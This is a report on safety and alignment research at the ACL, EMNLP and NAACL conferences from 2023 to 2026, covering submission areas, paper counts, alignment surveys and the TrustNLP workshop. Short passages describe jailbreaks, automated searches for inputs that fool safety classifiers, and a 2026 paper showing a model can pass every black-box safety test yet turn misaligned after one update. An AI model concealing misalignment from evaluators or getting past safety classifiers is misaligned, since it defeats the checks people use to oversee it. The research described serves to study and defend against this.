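# Safety and alignment research at the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences, 2023 to 2025

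## How the conferences work and where safety papers are submitted

ACL, EMNLP and NAACL are the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. All three belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society whose annual meeting is also called ACL. EMNLP is the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, and NAACL is the conference of the association's North American chapter. ACL and EMNLP meet every year. NAACL skips some years, and met in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2023. These three conferences, the European chapter's conference (EACL) and their associated workshops are collectively called \*ACL venues. The ACL Anthology, a free online archive, hosts their papers.

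EMNLP began as a workshop with 14 accepted papers. Its thirtieth edition, in 2025, drew more than 8,000 submissions, according to the front matter of its proceedings, ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a growing number of papers at these conferences dealt with preventing harmful, false or misused output from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind such chatbots. Many of these safety papers concern alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers, its users or society want, usually by training it further after its initial training on text. Others study jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as a request for weapon-making instructions presented as a scene in a novel. Still others study factuality,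 which is whether a model's statements are true and whether sources support them. People often call failures of factuality hallucinations.

### The path of a paper

Since 2024, papers have reached these conferences through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service that grew out of a 2020 proposal, according to ARR's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences*. Authors submit to ARR at one of several deadlines a year and pick a submission area, a topic heading such as "Machine Translation" or "Question Answering", which ARR uses to help find reviewers and an area chair. Authors must pick exactly one area, though a reviewer may sign up for several, according to ARR's *Response to ACL 2023 Questions*. The reviewers assess the paper without knowing who the authors are, and the area chair summarizes their reviews in a meta-review.

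At this point, no conference has accepted the paper. The authors can revise and resubmit it in a later cycle, or they can commit it, which means submitting the paper and its reviews to a particular conference for a decision. The conference's senior area chairs make recommendations, and its program chairs decide. They accept some papers to the main conference and consider the others for Findings, a second and less selective tier of publication, which the EMNLP 2025 chairs reserved for "solid work with sufficient substance, quality and novelty". They reject papers that are not accepted to either.

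Most of the selection happens before the acceptance decisions, when authors read their reviews and decide whether to go on. The EMNLP 2025 chairs counted 8,174 submissions, but authors committed only 4,512 of them for a decision. The rest include 778 that authors withdrew before the papers had three reviews and 670 that failed an initial check. The main conference accepted 1,811 papers (22 percent of submissions) and Findings accepted 1,417 (17 percent). Together, they accepted more than 70 percent of the committed papers.

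In 2023, unlike in later years, ACL and EMNLP let authors submit either directly to the conference or through ACL Rolling Review (ARR). ACL received 4,559 direct submissions that year and only 305 through ARR. From October 2026, ARR caps submissions to match the number of available reviewers and limits each author to 20, so submission counts from before and after that date will not be comparable.

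A workshop is a smaller meeting on a narrower subject, held alongside a conference but with its own organizers, call for papers and deadline. ACL 2026 hosted 37 workshops. One was the 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop (TrustNLP), which covers fairness, privacy, explanation, robustness and safety. Its deadline was 5 March 2026, two months after the last ARR deadline for the conference itself.

### No area of its own: 2023 to mid-2025

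ACL (2022) posted its first call for the 2023 conference on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and its second on 20 December, about three weeks after it. The second call, ACL's *Main Conference* (2022), did not list safety or alignment among its areas. Authors could submit safety papers under "Ethics and NLP", "Large Language Models" or "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". They could also submit to that year's special theme, "Reality Check", for which the organizers wanted papers on how language systems still fail. The organizers' examples included adversarial attacks (inputs built to make a model fail).

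Submission figures for every area are available for this one conference, ACL 2023. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) lists 54 direct submissions to ethics, 252 to large language models, 189 to interpretability and 110 to the theme. Going by the percentages they published, the chairs accepted 12 of the 54 ethics papers to the main conference and 17 to Findings. For large language models, more papers went to the main conference (71) than to Findings (53). The ethics numbers are too small to be good evidence of prejudice.

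The acceptance rates for single areas are also not comparable with the overall main-conference rate of 20.73 percent in the same table, because the direct submissions listed by area add up to 3,693, not 4,559. The missing papers were probably withdrawn by their authors or rejected early by the chairs, and leaving them out inflates each area's rate relative to the overall rate. The figures don't show how many of the 54 or the 252 were about safety, because Ethics included much work on social bias and the area for large language models covered anything about how such models work or learn.

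EMNLP 2023 offered similar submission areas. EMNLP's *Call for Papers* (2023), sent out on 19 April, lists "Ethics in NLP", "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" and an interpretability area, but again no area named for safety. The *Call for Papers* on the association's website also lists a theme track, "Language Models and the Future of NLP", which was broad enough to take some safety work.

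For 2024 the best guide is ARR's own list, since ARR was by then handling the reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) sets out the 26 areas on offer that April, with keywords under each to help authors choose. The word "safety" is not among them. "Alignment" occurs once, in "word/phrase alignment", which is an old term for matching up the words of two sentences and has nothing to do with the behavior of chatbots. The subjects that make up safety research are there, but in pieces:

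- "Red teaming", which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures, stands under Language Modeling, along with "security and privacy".
- Adversarial attacks come under Interpretability and Analysis of Models.
- "Factuality" appears twice, under Dialogue and under Summarization, while fact checking belongs to NLP Applications.
- Bias in models, and "policy and governance", come under Ethics, Bias, and Fairness.

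In 2024, Language Modeling was the most natural area for a jailbreak paper. A paper on hallucinated summaries went to Summarization, where most of its reviewers would work on summarization. The list of areas fits EMNLP 2024 best, because ARR added Language Modeling only that April, "in response to many requests", after authors had already submitted their papers for that year's NAACL and ACL. At those two conferences, more of the safety papers probably went to the ethics and interpretability areas.

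NAACL 2025 also took its papers from ARR, so it probably used similar headings. ACL 2025 used the same ones. ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* lists "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness", "Language Modeling" and "Human-centered NLP", but no area for safety or alignment. The submission deadline was 15 February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

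### "Safety and Alignment in LLMs", and what came after

The organizers of EMNLP 2025 sent out the conference's *Call for Main Conference Papers* (2025) on 7 February 2025, eight days before that deadline. The full list of topics, in EMNLP's *First Call for Papers*, begins with "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" and has a separate entry for "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" further down. The two 2023 calls, ARR's 2024 list and the call for ACL 2025 had no area for safety and alignment.

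Unlike the 2023 lists, this one is not alphabetical, so someone chose to put safety first, though how much that means is open to interpretation. The next three areas are agents, human-AI interaction and retrieval-augmented models (models that look things up before they answer), all of which had grown with LLMs. The general area for language modeling is gone. The organizers seem to have split it up because it had become too big, then put several of the new areas, including safety, at the top.

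The program chairs' message in the ACL proceedings for EMNLP 2025 discusses reviewer discipline, acceptance rates and the special theme at some length but does not mention the new safety and alignment area. Chairs do sometimes give reasons for such changes. Rogers and colleagues wrote that they kept large language models separate from machine learning at the suggestion of the EMNLP 2022 chairs, and that they added two areas on linguistic diversity and multilingual work because community members had asked for them. No comparable statement has turned up about why the safety and alignment area was added or removed.

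EACL 2026 and ACL 2026 both drew on the October 2025 ARR cycle, so a safety paper submitted that month could go to either. EACL offered "Ethics and NLP" but had no area for language models, while ACL's call for the 2026 meeting, *Main Conference*, kept "Safety and Alignment in LLMs".

EMNLP then dropped the area it had introduced. The nearest headings in its 2026 *Call for Main Conference Papers* are "LLM Security" and "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness". Work on jailbreaks and leaks of private data fits easily under security. Work on training a model to be honest, or on whose values it should follow, fits much less well and would have to go to ethics, language modeling or human-centered NLP. By late November 2026, ACL Rolling Review's list had no area named for safety, alignment or security.

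| Venue | Year | Area named for safety, alignment or security | Nearest other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 2023 | none | Ethics and NLP; Large Language Models |
| EMNLP | 2023 | none | Ethics in NLP; Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models |
| ARR list | April 2024 | none | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness; Language Modeling |
| ACL | 2025 | none | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness; Language Modeling |
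| EMNLP | 2025 | Safety and Alignment in LLMs | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness |
| EACL | 2026 | none | Ethics and NLP |
| ACL | 2026 | Safety and Alignment in LLMs | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness; Language Models |
| EMNLP | 2026 | LLM Security | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness; Language Modeling |
| ARR list | November 2026 | none | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness; Language Modeling |

The organizers may have dropped "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" to bring their list into line with ARR's, which explains the last rows at least as well as a retreat from safety does. The areas of EMNLP 2026 are almost word for word those of ARR. Apart from the theme and small differences of wording, EMNLP has "LLM Security", which ARR lacks, and ARR has an area for low-resourced languages, which EMNLP lacks. "LLM Efficiency" and "Retrieval-Augmented Language Models" also disappeared between the two EMNLP calls, and the loss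 of the efficiency heading probably doesn't mean that interest in efficiency fell. Still, someone chose to give security a heading and not alignment, and the call doesn't explain why.

### What an area changes

A paper's area mainly affects who reviews it. At ACL 2023 each area had at least two senior area chairs, who recruited the area chairs under them, and the organizers then matched reviewers to papers by area, type of contribution and language. About 71 percent of reviews paired an English-language paper with a reviewer who matched it on both area and type of contribution. Even reviewers matched by area may not be interested in a paper's subject. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 54 percent of reviewers had encountered this problem, and they suspect it leads to lukewarm reviews that find little wrong and recommend little. A jailbreak paper submitted under Language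 Modeling in 2024 risked getting an uninterested reviewer, because the area also covered pre-training, scaling and prompting.

EMNLP 2025 had a separate area called "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" and appointed five of its 168 senior area chairs to it: Greg Durrett, Kai-Wei Chang, Leon Derczynski, Ninareh Mehrabi and Zhuosheng Zhang. Five others handled ethics. Having its own area also gives a topic some visibility at the conference. The EMNLP 2025 chairs wanted every area represented among the 325 papers they picked for talks, and senior area chairs could give an award within their own area.

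A separate area also makes it possible to count the papers on a subject, but only if somebody publishes the counts. ARR's editors wrote in 2024 that keywords might one day show which subjects "are growing and may need their own areas". At the two conferences that had a safety area, EMNLP 2025 and ACL 2026, the chairs released figures by area only for the special theme. At EMNLP 2025, the theme drew 100 committed papers, of which 41 were accepted to the main conference and 32 to Findings. For ACL 2026, ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) reports 124 theme submissions out of 12,148 overall, with 29 accepted to the main conference and 27 to Findings. The numbers of papers submitted and accepted under "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" are not public for either year.

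Even those figures would miss much of the work, because authors pick a single area for each paper and do not have to put safety work under the safety heading. A test of whether coding assistants write insecure programs may be submitted under code models, and a study of hallucination in medical answers under question answering. The choice of heading does not change the standard a paper has to meet or the tiers it can reach. The published proceedings list papers by title and author but not by area, so anyone counting the safety papers has to go through titles and abstracts.

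## How many safety papers were published, and on what

The best available counts of safety and alignment papers at \*ACL venues come from two groups of researchers who went through the abstracts by hand. One group studied which languages safety research covers, and the other studied what alignment researchers are trying to align models to. Neither set out to measure the size of the field.

### Papers that mention safety

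Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, searched abstracts from all \*ACL venues between 2020 and 2024, workshops included, for the words "safe" and "safety". They read the nearly 300 papers that turned up and sorted them into seven categories:

- jailbreaking attacks, including work on detecting them
- toxicity and bias, in training data or in a model's output
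- factuality and hallucination
- privacy, which covers memorized personal data, leaks, and making a model forget
- policy
- LLM alignment, which also took papers that spanned several of the other topics
- not related to safety

The last category took 28 percent of the papers, and the group dropped those. As a check, four pairs of annotators each labeled a separate set of 20 papers. Their agreement on topic averaged 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for labels like these, though agreement varied a fair amount between pairs (a standard deviation of 0.19). The ACL Anthology lists the survey, by Yong and colleagues, in the main conference of EMNLP 2025.

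The bars in the yearly chart in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) add up to 218 safety papers in five years, 153 of them from 2024. The last column below, also from that study, shows how many papers the three main conferences accepted, excluding Findings and workshops.

| Year | Safety papers, \*ACL venues | English only | Another language, or several | All main-conference papers, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL |
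|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1,529 |
| 2021 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 2,030 |
| 2022 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 1,966 |
| 2023 | 34 | 26 | 8 | 2,118 |
| 2024 | 153 | 118 | 35 | 2,762 |
| 2025 | no count | no count | no count | 4,200 |

Some of the rise came from growth in the conferences themselves. The main conferences published 30 percent more papers in 2024 than in 2023, mostly because NAACL did not meet in 2023. Had safety papers grown at the same rate, there would have been about 44 in 2024. There were 153, so the topic's share of papers rose to roughly three and a half times its 2023 level. The comparison is inexact because the safety counts include workshop papers and the conference totals do not, but no plausible correction would explain a difference that large.

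Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) collected everything the three conferences published, including Findings and workshops, for *HalluCitation Matters*, a study of references to papers that don't exist. Their table adds up to 7,236 papers in 2024 and 10,606 in 2025, an increase of 47 percent. Safety would have needed about 224 papers in 2025 to keep its 2024 share.

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety papers for these conferences in 2025. The closest is a pooled figure from Silva, who used a language model to classify 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences on machine learning, NLP and AI ethics by their titles and abstracts. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 (1.5 percent of that year's papers), 580 in 2024 (4.0 percent) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). The NLP conferences may not have followed this trend, because most of the safety papers appeared at machine learning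 conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. For ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, the text gives only a combined figure for safety and ethics, about 1,590 papers over six years, or 11 percent of the papers they accepted.

A better count could be made for EMNLP 2025. Sakai and colleagues found a spreadsheet, linked from the conference program, that gives the accepted papers' areas, which the proceedings leave out. They used it to look for fake references, which were relatively common in the new safety and alignment area. They suspect that qualified reviewers are hard to find for new topics.

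Counts of safety papers depend heavily on the definition used. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 safety and ethics papers among 102,329 from twelve venues, filtering first by 216 keywords and then with a language model. They counted work on the robustness, uncertainty and explanation of any machine learning system as safety. When Silva matched the two datasets, only 27 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety met Silva's narrower definition. The two datasets agreed 81 percent of the time on ethics. Silva also puts truthfulness in a separate class and counts most work on social bias as ethics, so Silva's safety category leaves out much of what Yong and colleagues counted.

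### Whether ChatGPT caused the rise

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after authors had submitted their papers for that year's conferences. The deadline for direct submissions to ACL 2023 was about seven weeks later, on 20 January, so many of that conference's safety papers were probably already under way when ChatGPT came out. The EMNLP 2023 deadline was in June. Papers for the 2024 conferences went through review cycles that began in December 2023 (NAACL), February 2024 (ACL) and June 2024 (EMNLP), all more than a year after the release.

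The counts fit this schedule well, growing slowly to 13 papers in 2022, then rising to 34 in 2023 and 153 in 2024. But they also fit several other explanations. Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, which gave university groups capable models that they could retrain and attack themselves. GPT-4 was released in spring 2023, when there was also a heated public debate about AI risk. The rise seems unlikely without ChatGPT, but yearly totals can't separate its effect from those of the other events.

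Research on language models in general was also growing. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the number of papers about them at ACL was nearly flat before 2022 and reached roughly 445 in 2025. Almost any subject that could be studied in connection with language models would have grown too.

Researchers may also have started calling older kinds of work "safety". NLP researchers had studied toxic language and social bias for years before ChatGPT. In *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, social bias peaked at 26 percent of such papers at ACL in the third quarter of 2022, then settled below 15 percent. A search for "safety" could miss a 2020 paper on "toxicity" but find similar work from 2024 because its author called it "safety". The count by Yong and colleagues certainly includes some of the older kind of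 work, since they mention two 2021 papers on detecting disinformation in Bulgarian and offensive language in Nepali.

Renaming probably doesn't explain most of the rise, though. Silva's classification is based on a paper's topic, so a bias paper with "safety" added to its abstract should usually still be counted as ethics. Across the ten conferences, ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. The topics of safety papers also changed. In 2020 more than half were about understanding how models work, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining models. Much of the newer work had no real equivalent before chatbots were trained to refuse requests.

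### What the alignment papers are about

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, started from alignment instead of safety. By sociotechnical alignment they mean making a system's behavior socially desirable, as opposed to merely good at its task. They began with 37,260 English abstracts in the ACL Anthology, from 2022 to early August 2025, and narrowed them down in four steps:

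1. They kept abstracts that matched at least two of their keywords, among them "alignment", "moral", "feedback" and "preferences". This left 1,089.
2. They grouped these by topic automatically and removed groups that were clearly about something else, such as medical NLP or code generation. This left 790.
3. Three annotators read all 790 titles and abstracts and found 497 papers that were really about alignment.
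4. They kept the papers on text that had a sociotechnical focus, which left 281.

More than a third of the papers that matched two keywords and passed automatic cleaning were false positives. The 497 alignment papers make up 1.3 percent of the abstracts. They can't be added to the 218 safety papers because many papers must be in both sets. The search stopped before EMNLP 2025.

Dönmez and Falenska then grouped the 281 papers by the vocabulary of their abstracts:

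| What alignment means in these papers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning from people's preferences | 75 |
| Fitting values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Resisting jailbreaks and avoiding harmful behavior | 32 |
| Fitting individual users | 25 |
| Carrying alignment over to other languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in dialogue | 17 |

The count of 32 papers on jailbreaks and harmful behavior understates the amount of safety work. The automatic method puts each paper in a single group, so a paper that uses preference data to make a model safer can easily end up in the first row. When the annotators labeled each paper's alignment target by hand, safety was the most common target they could identify.

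*PKU-SafeRLHF*, by Ji, Hong and colleagues (ACL 2025), is an example of such work. It supplies data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It also has 166,800 comparisons between answers. For some of these, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for others they made one overall choice.

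Separate judgments of helpfulness and safety are useful because the two goals can conflict. A refusal to answer is usually harmless but often useless, and a single rating wouldn't show which goal the annotator put first. With both judgments, developers can decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The researchers used the data to train a moderation model that grades severity, and to train language models for safety. The answers in the dataset came from Llama-family models of 2023 and 2024, so the mistakes in them are those of much weaker systems than the ones in use now.

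### Truthfulness papers that never mention safety

The biggest gap in a search for "safe" and "safety" is research on factuality. Yong and colleagues had a category for it, but it included only papers whose abstracts used one of the two words. Researchers who work on hallucination often have no reason to use either word, and describe their problem as one of evaluation, summarization or question answering.

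One of the best-known factuality papers of the period falls straight through this hole. *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues, appeared in the main conference of EMNLP 2023, and its abstract contains neither word. The problem it addresses is that a long answer is usually part right and part wrong, so marking the whole thing true or false is not much use. The researchers had models write biographies, split each biography into short statements with one piece of information apiece, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. If a biography *y* contains the set of statements *A*, its score is

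*f(y)* = (number of statements in *A* that Wikipedia supports) / (number of statements in *A*)

and a model's score is the average of *f* over the biographies it agrees to write. This measures precision only. A model loses nothing for leaving out important facts, or for declining to write about obscure people.

Human checkers gave the early 2023 version of ChatGPT a score of 58 percent. Because checking by hand is slow, the researchers also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's score to within 2 percentage points. They ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 other models, which they estimated would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The score and the models are now out of date, but the method of splitting an answer into small claims remained in use. VeriScore, from the Findings of EMNLP 2024, extracts only the claims that can be verified and checks them against web search results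 instead of Wikipedia.

The number of other papers like this is unknown. Searching for "hallucination" and "factuality" would find many of them, but also a lot of work on summarization that was not intended as safety research.

### The dominance of English

English-only papers outnumbered all other safety papers by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Yong and colleagues also found that researchers had studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Many of the other languages appeared mostly in large multilingual comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6 percent did not name the language they studied, while every paper on another language did.

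This matters because safety training often doesn't carry over from one language to another. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed an ACL 2024 paper that had scored models for harmlessness in ten languages. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, scored 94.0 in English but 18.4 in Bengali, and ChatGPT scored 99.0 and 62.6. Newer models have replaced both, but the problem with reporting only averages is still relevant. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score in any language was worse (62.6 against 70.1), so a developer who looked only at averages would have picked the model with the worse failure.

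Yong and colleagues write that the growth in safety research was disproportionately in English-only papers, but their figures don't support this. English-only papers were 25 of 31 from 2020 to 2022 (81 percent) and 144 of 187 in 2023 and 2024 (77 percent). The gap between the number of English-only papers and the number of other papers widened because the whole field grew while English's share stayed roughly the same.

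Yong and colleagues also found that 25 percent of the papers on a single language other than English appeared at workshops, compared with 17 percent of the English-only papers. They take this as a sign that such work faces a higher barrier at the main conferences. They may be right, but the 25 percent represents a dozen papers at most, and some authors may have preferred a workshop where people knew the language. The data don't include rejected papers, so they can't show whether the main conferences rejected this work more often.

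One of their proposals is to publish the languages each paper covers, so that anyone could track the gap without reading hundreds of papers. This would take very little work, because the submission form already collects this information but keeps it private.

### Whose values

Dönmez and Falenska's annotators labelled what each of the 281 papers was trying to align, and their most common label was "underspecified". Many papers described their goal as alignment with "human values" or "preferences" without explaining which values or which humans. Safety papers tended to take their standards from existing datasets without examining whether those standards were valid or suited a different population.

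The criticism is partly an effect of the method, since the annotators worked from titles and abstracts, and a paper may state a target that its abstract leaves out. Dönmez and Falenska read all the papers on values, morals and culture more closely, but only a selection of the others. Papers on preference learning can also arguably leave out the target, because someone who invents a better way to learn from comparisons doesn't need to choose the values; whoever supplies the comparisons does that.

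But the choice is then made somewhere less visible. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the people who built the dataset chose the 19 categories of harm, and the annotators decided which answers were worse. Anyone who trains a model on the data inherits those judgments, probably without examining them. Some researchers do state where their standards come from. Several papers in the collection measure a model's values with established psychological surveys or compare its answers with those of a particular national population, so readers can at least dispute the choice.

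Dönmez and Falenska ask authors to state what behavior they want, whose judgments they used to define it, and how far they intend the result to generalize. They don't claim that better definitions would settle whose values should take priority.

The people whose judgments are missing can be worse off as a result. Silva cites papers on removing toxic language (NAACL 2021) and on alignment training (ACL 2025) that found these safety measures harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. Those papers describe the problem as one of ethics, so Silva doesn't count them as safety papers.

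## The TrustNLP workshops

The Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP) has treated fairness and safety, which Silva counts separately, as parts of the same subject since before ChatGPT. It first met online on 10 June 2021, alongside that year's NAACL. Four of its seven organizers, Yada Pruksachatkun, Anil Ramakrishna, Satyapriya Krishna and Jwala Dhamala, worked at Amazon's Alexa AI. The others were Kai-Wei Chang of UCLA (also a visiting academic at Amazon), Tanaya Guha of the University of Warwick and Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California.

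The organizers explained their reason for the workshop in the front matter of TrustNLP's first proceedings, *First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021). NLP researchers had mostly tried to make models more accurate, and had recently begun to work on fairness and privacy. But they seldom considered these goals together, even though the goals can conflict. The organizers invited work on these goals and on explaining what models do.

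### Why fairness and privacy can conflict

Their example was that a fairness check needs personal data. Suppose a company wants to know whether its filter for abusive messages treats two groups of users equally:

1. It takes 1,000 harmless messages from each group and counts how many the filter wrongly blocks.
2. It finds 30 mistakes in one group and 10 in the other, so the filter is three times as likely to silence the first group.
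3. To get those two numbers, the company had to know which group each writer belonged to, which may mean knowing their race, sex or disability.
4. If privacy rules stop the company from collecting that information, it sees only 40 mistakes in 2,000 messages. An error rate of 2 percent gives no hint that one group fares worse.

Differential privacy, one of the topics on the 2021 list, partly solves this problem. It adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's data were included. A company could then publish error rates by group without exposing anyone. But somebody still has to collect the data, and the noise distorts the figures most for small groups, which are often the groups a fairness check is meant to protect.

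### Six editions

TrustNLP has met every year since, at ACL in 2023 and 2026 and at NAACL in the other years. There was no NAACL in 2023.

| Year | Host | Date | Submitted | Accepted | In the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | NAACL, online | 10 June | not given | 11 | 8 |
| 2022 | NAACL, Seattle | 14 July | not given | not given | 8 |
| 2023 | ACL, Toronto | 14 July | 57 | 41 | 28 |
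| 2024 | NAACL, Mexico City | 21 June | 44 | 40 | 21 |
| 2025 | NAACL, Albuquerque | 3 May | 66 | 45 | 38 |
| 2026 | ACL, San Diego | 4 July | not given | not given | 41 |

The submission figures come from the organizers' introductions to *The Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023), *The Fourth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024) and *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025). The 2025 introduction gives 37 as the number of papers in the proceedings, but the table of contents lists 38. The ACL Anthology's totals are one higher than these for every year from 2021 to 2025 because it counts the front matter as a paper.

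TrustNLP accepted 72 percent of submissions in 2023, 91 percent in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025. EMNLP accepted 39 percent in 2025 across its main conference and Findings. TrustNLP is much easier to get into, though the difference in rates exaggerates this, because many authors withdraw from the main conferences after seeing their reviews and some TrustNLP submissions had already been reviewed elsewhere.

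### How the topics changed

The 2021 organizers listed eight topics, including differential privacy, fairness and bias, explainability, accountability and causal inference. Privacy, fairness and explanation were still on the list in 2025, though the organizers had rewritten most of it around language models. By then they also wanted papers on red-teaming, alignment, human preferences, hallucination and toxic language. They dropped accountability and causal inference in 2025 but restored both in 2026, when they also added unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

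The 2024 proceedings already contained some of the newer work. Lal and colleagues automated the search for inputs that fool a safety classifier and represent a kind of harm not seen before. Fu and colleagues trained models on examples of refusals so that they would handle malicious long documents safely and still do ordinary language tasks.

*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sorts all 144 papers in the six proceedings by topic. A paper can have more than one topic, and a few have none.

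| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Explanation | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

None of the papers in the first two years were about truthfulness, but more than a third were in 2025. Papers on explanation nearly disappeared, then returned in 2026. The early ones were mostly about which words had led a model to its answer, while many of the 2026 papers report experiments that change particular components inside the model to see what happens.

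The safety row is the least reliable. One of the researchers labeled every paper from its title and abstract, two language models did the same, and the researcher then settled the disagreements. Before that, the researcher and the models agreed less on safety than on any other topic (Cohen's kappa of 0.53 and 0.51). The main difficulty is how to classify papers on attacks. For 2025, the researcher labeled five papers on red-teaming and jailbreak defenses as robustness alone, while one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, labeled all five as safety too. If such papers count as safety, the topic grew earlier than the table suggests.

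The workshop has done little about the conflict between privacy and fairness, which its founders used as their example. Its organizers described the conflict again in 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 they still thought that research on these goals was "siloed". But none of the nine papers that Gupta and colleagues labeled as privacy also has the fairness label. Three papers are about how fairness relates to explanation. In one of them, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2024) found that methods that improved one did not reliably improve the other.

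### Two papers, from 2022 and 2026

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir presented *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* They studied Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on people's moral judgments to say whether an action is right or wrong. To find out whether it had learned any consistent principles, they gave it questionnaires like those psychologists use to measure people's moral views. Its answers were sometimes inconsistent, but they tended to mirror the principles of its annotators' demographic groups. Delphi's behavior thus showed the problem of unstated values that Dönmez and Falenska later found in much of the alignment literature.

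*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, is about whether safety tests remain valid after a developer trains a model further. Gupta and colleagues report that the paper proves black-box tests, in which evaluators see only a model's outputs, can't guarantee alignment after an update. A model can pass every such test and still become severely misaligned after a single training step on harmless data.

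A toy model illustrates this. It multiplies its input *x* by two stored numbers, *a* and *b*, so its output is *abx*. One version has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and another has *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Each version then trains for one step on the same example, with an input of 1, a target of 0, half the squared error as the loss, and a learning rate of 0.01. In the first version, both numbers fall to 0.99, so the model now multiplies its input by about 0.98. In the second, *a* barely changes but *b* falls to 0, so the model returns 0 for every input.

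Large language models have billions of such numbers, which leaves far more room for differences that tests can't detect. Bakman and colleagues found that the capacity for hidden bad behavior grows with a model's size. The proof shows that such a model is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one, which developers would need to know before deciding how much to worry. Repeating the safety tests after every update would be an easy precaution.

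### What a workshop offers

One advantage of submitting to TrustNLP is speed. The call for the 2025 edition, TrustNLP's *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, set a submission deadline of 7 February. Decisions were due on 1 March, and authors presented their papers on 3 May. Authors who submitted to ACL 2025 on 15 February had to wait until the end of July to present.

Papers that already had reviews from ARR or one of the conferences could take an even faster route. Authors submitted those reviews with a note on their revisions, and the paper's average score for soundness or excitement had to be above 2.5. The TrustNLP organizers raised this threshold to 2.75 for 2026. The fast track lets authors resubmit papers that the main conferences rejected, so some TrustNLP papers were first written for those conferences.

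Authors can also choose the non-archival option, which lets them present a paper at the workshop but keep it out of the proceedings. They can then publish it elsewhere, or present a paper that is already in Findings to a more specialized audience. In 2024, 19 of the 40 accepted papers were non-archival. Judging the workshop by its proceedings, as Gupta and colleagues do, leaves these papers out.

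TrustNLP had three invited speakers in 2025: Mor Geva, who studies how language models work internally; Eric Wallace of OpenAI, who works on security and privacy; and the privacy researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah. The main conferences have only a few invited speakers for all of NLP. The first TrustNLP workshop included a mentorship meeting. The proceedings contain papers on attacks in Tibetan script and red-teaming in Polish, which fits the finding by Yong and colleagues that non-English safety work appears relatively often at workshops.

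Amazon helped fund the 2023 and 2024 workshops, Capital One joined it in 2025, and Meta joined them in 2026. The organizers planned to spend the 2026 sponsorship money on diversity, participation and mentoring. All three sponsors in 2026 also had employees among the organizers. Anonymous review makes it harder to favor papers by a sponsor's staff, but the organizers still choose the topics and speakers.

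### Other safety workshops

The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms dealt with harmful language at these conferences before TrustNLP did. It held its sixth edition at NAACL on 14 July 2022, the same day TrustNLP held its second, according to NAACL's *Workshops*. PrivateNLP, a workshop on privacy, reached its seventh edition at ACL 2026.

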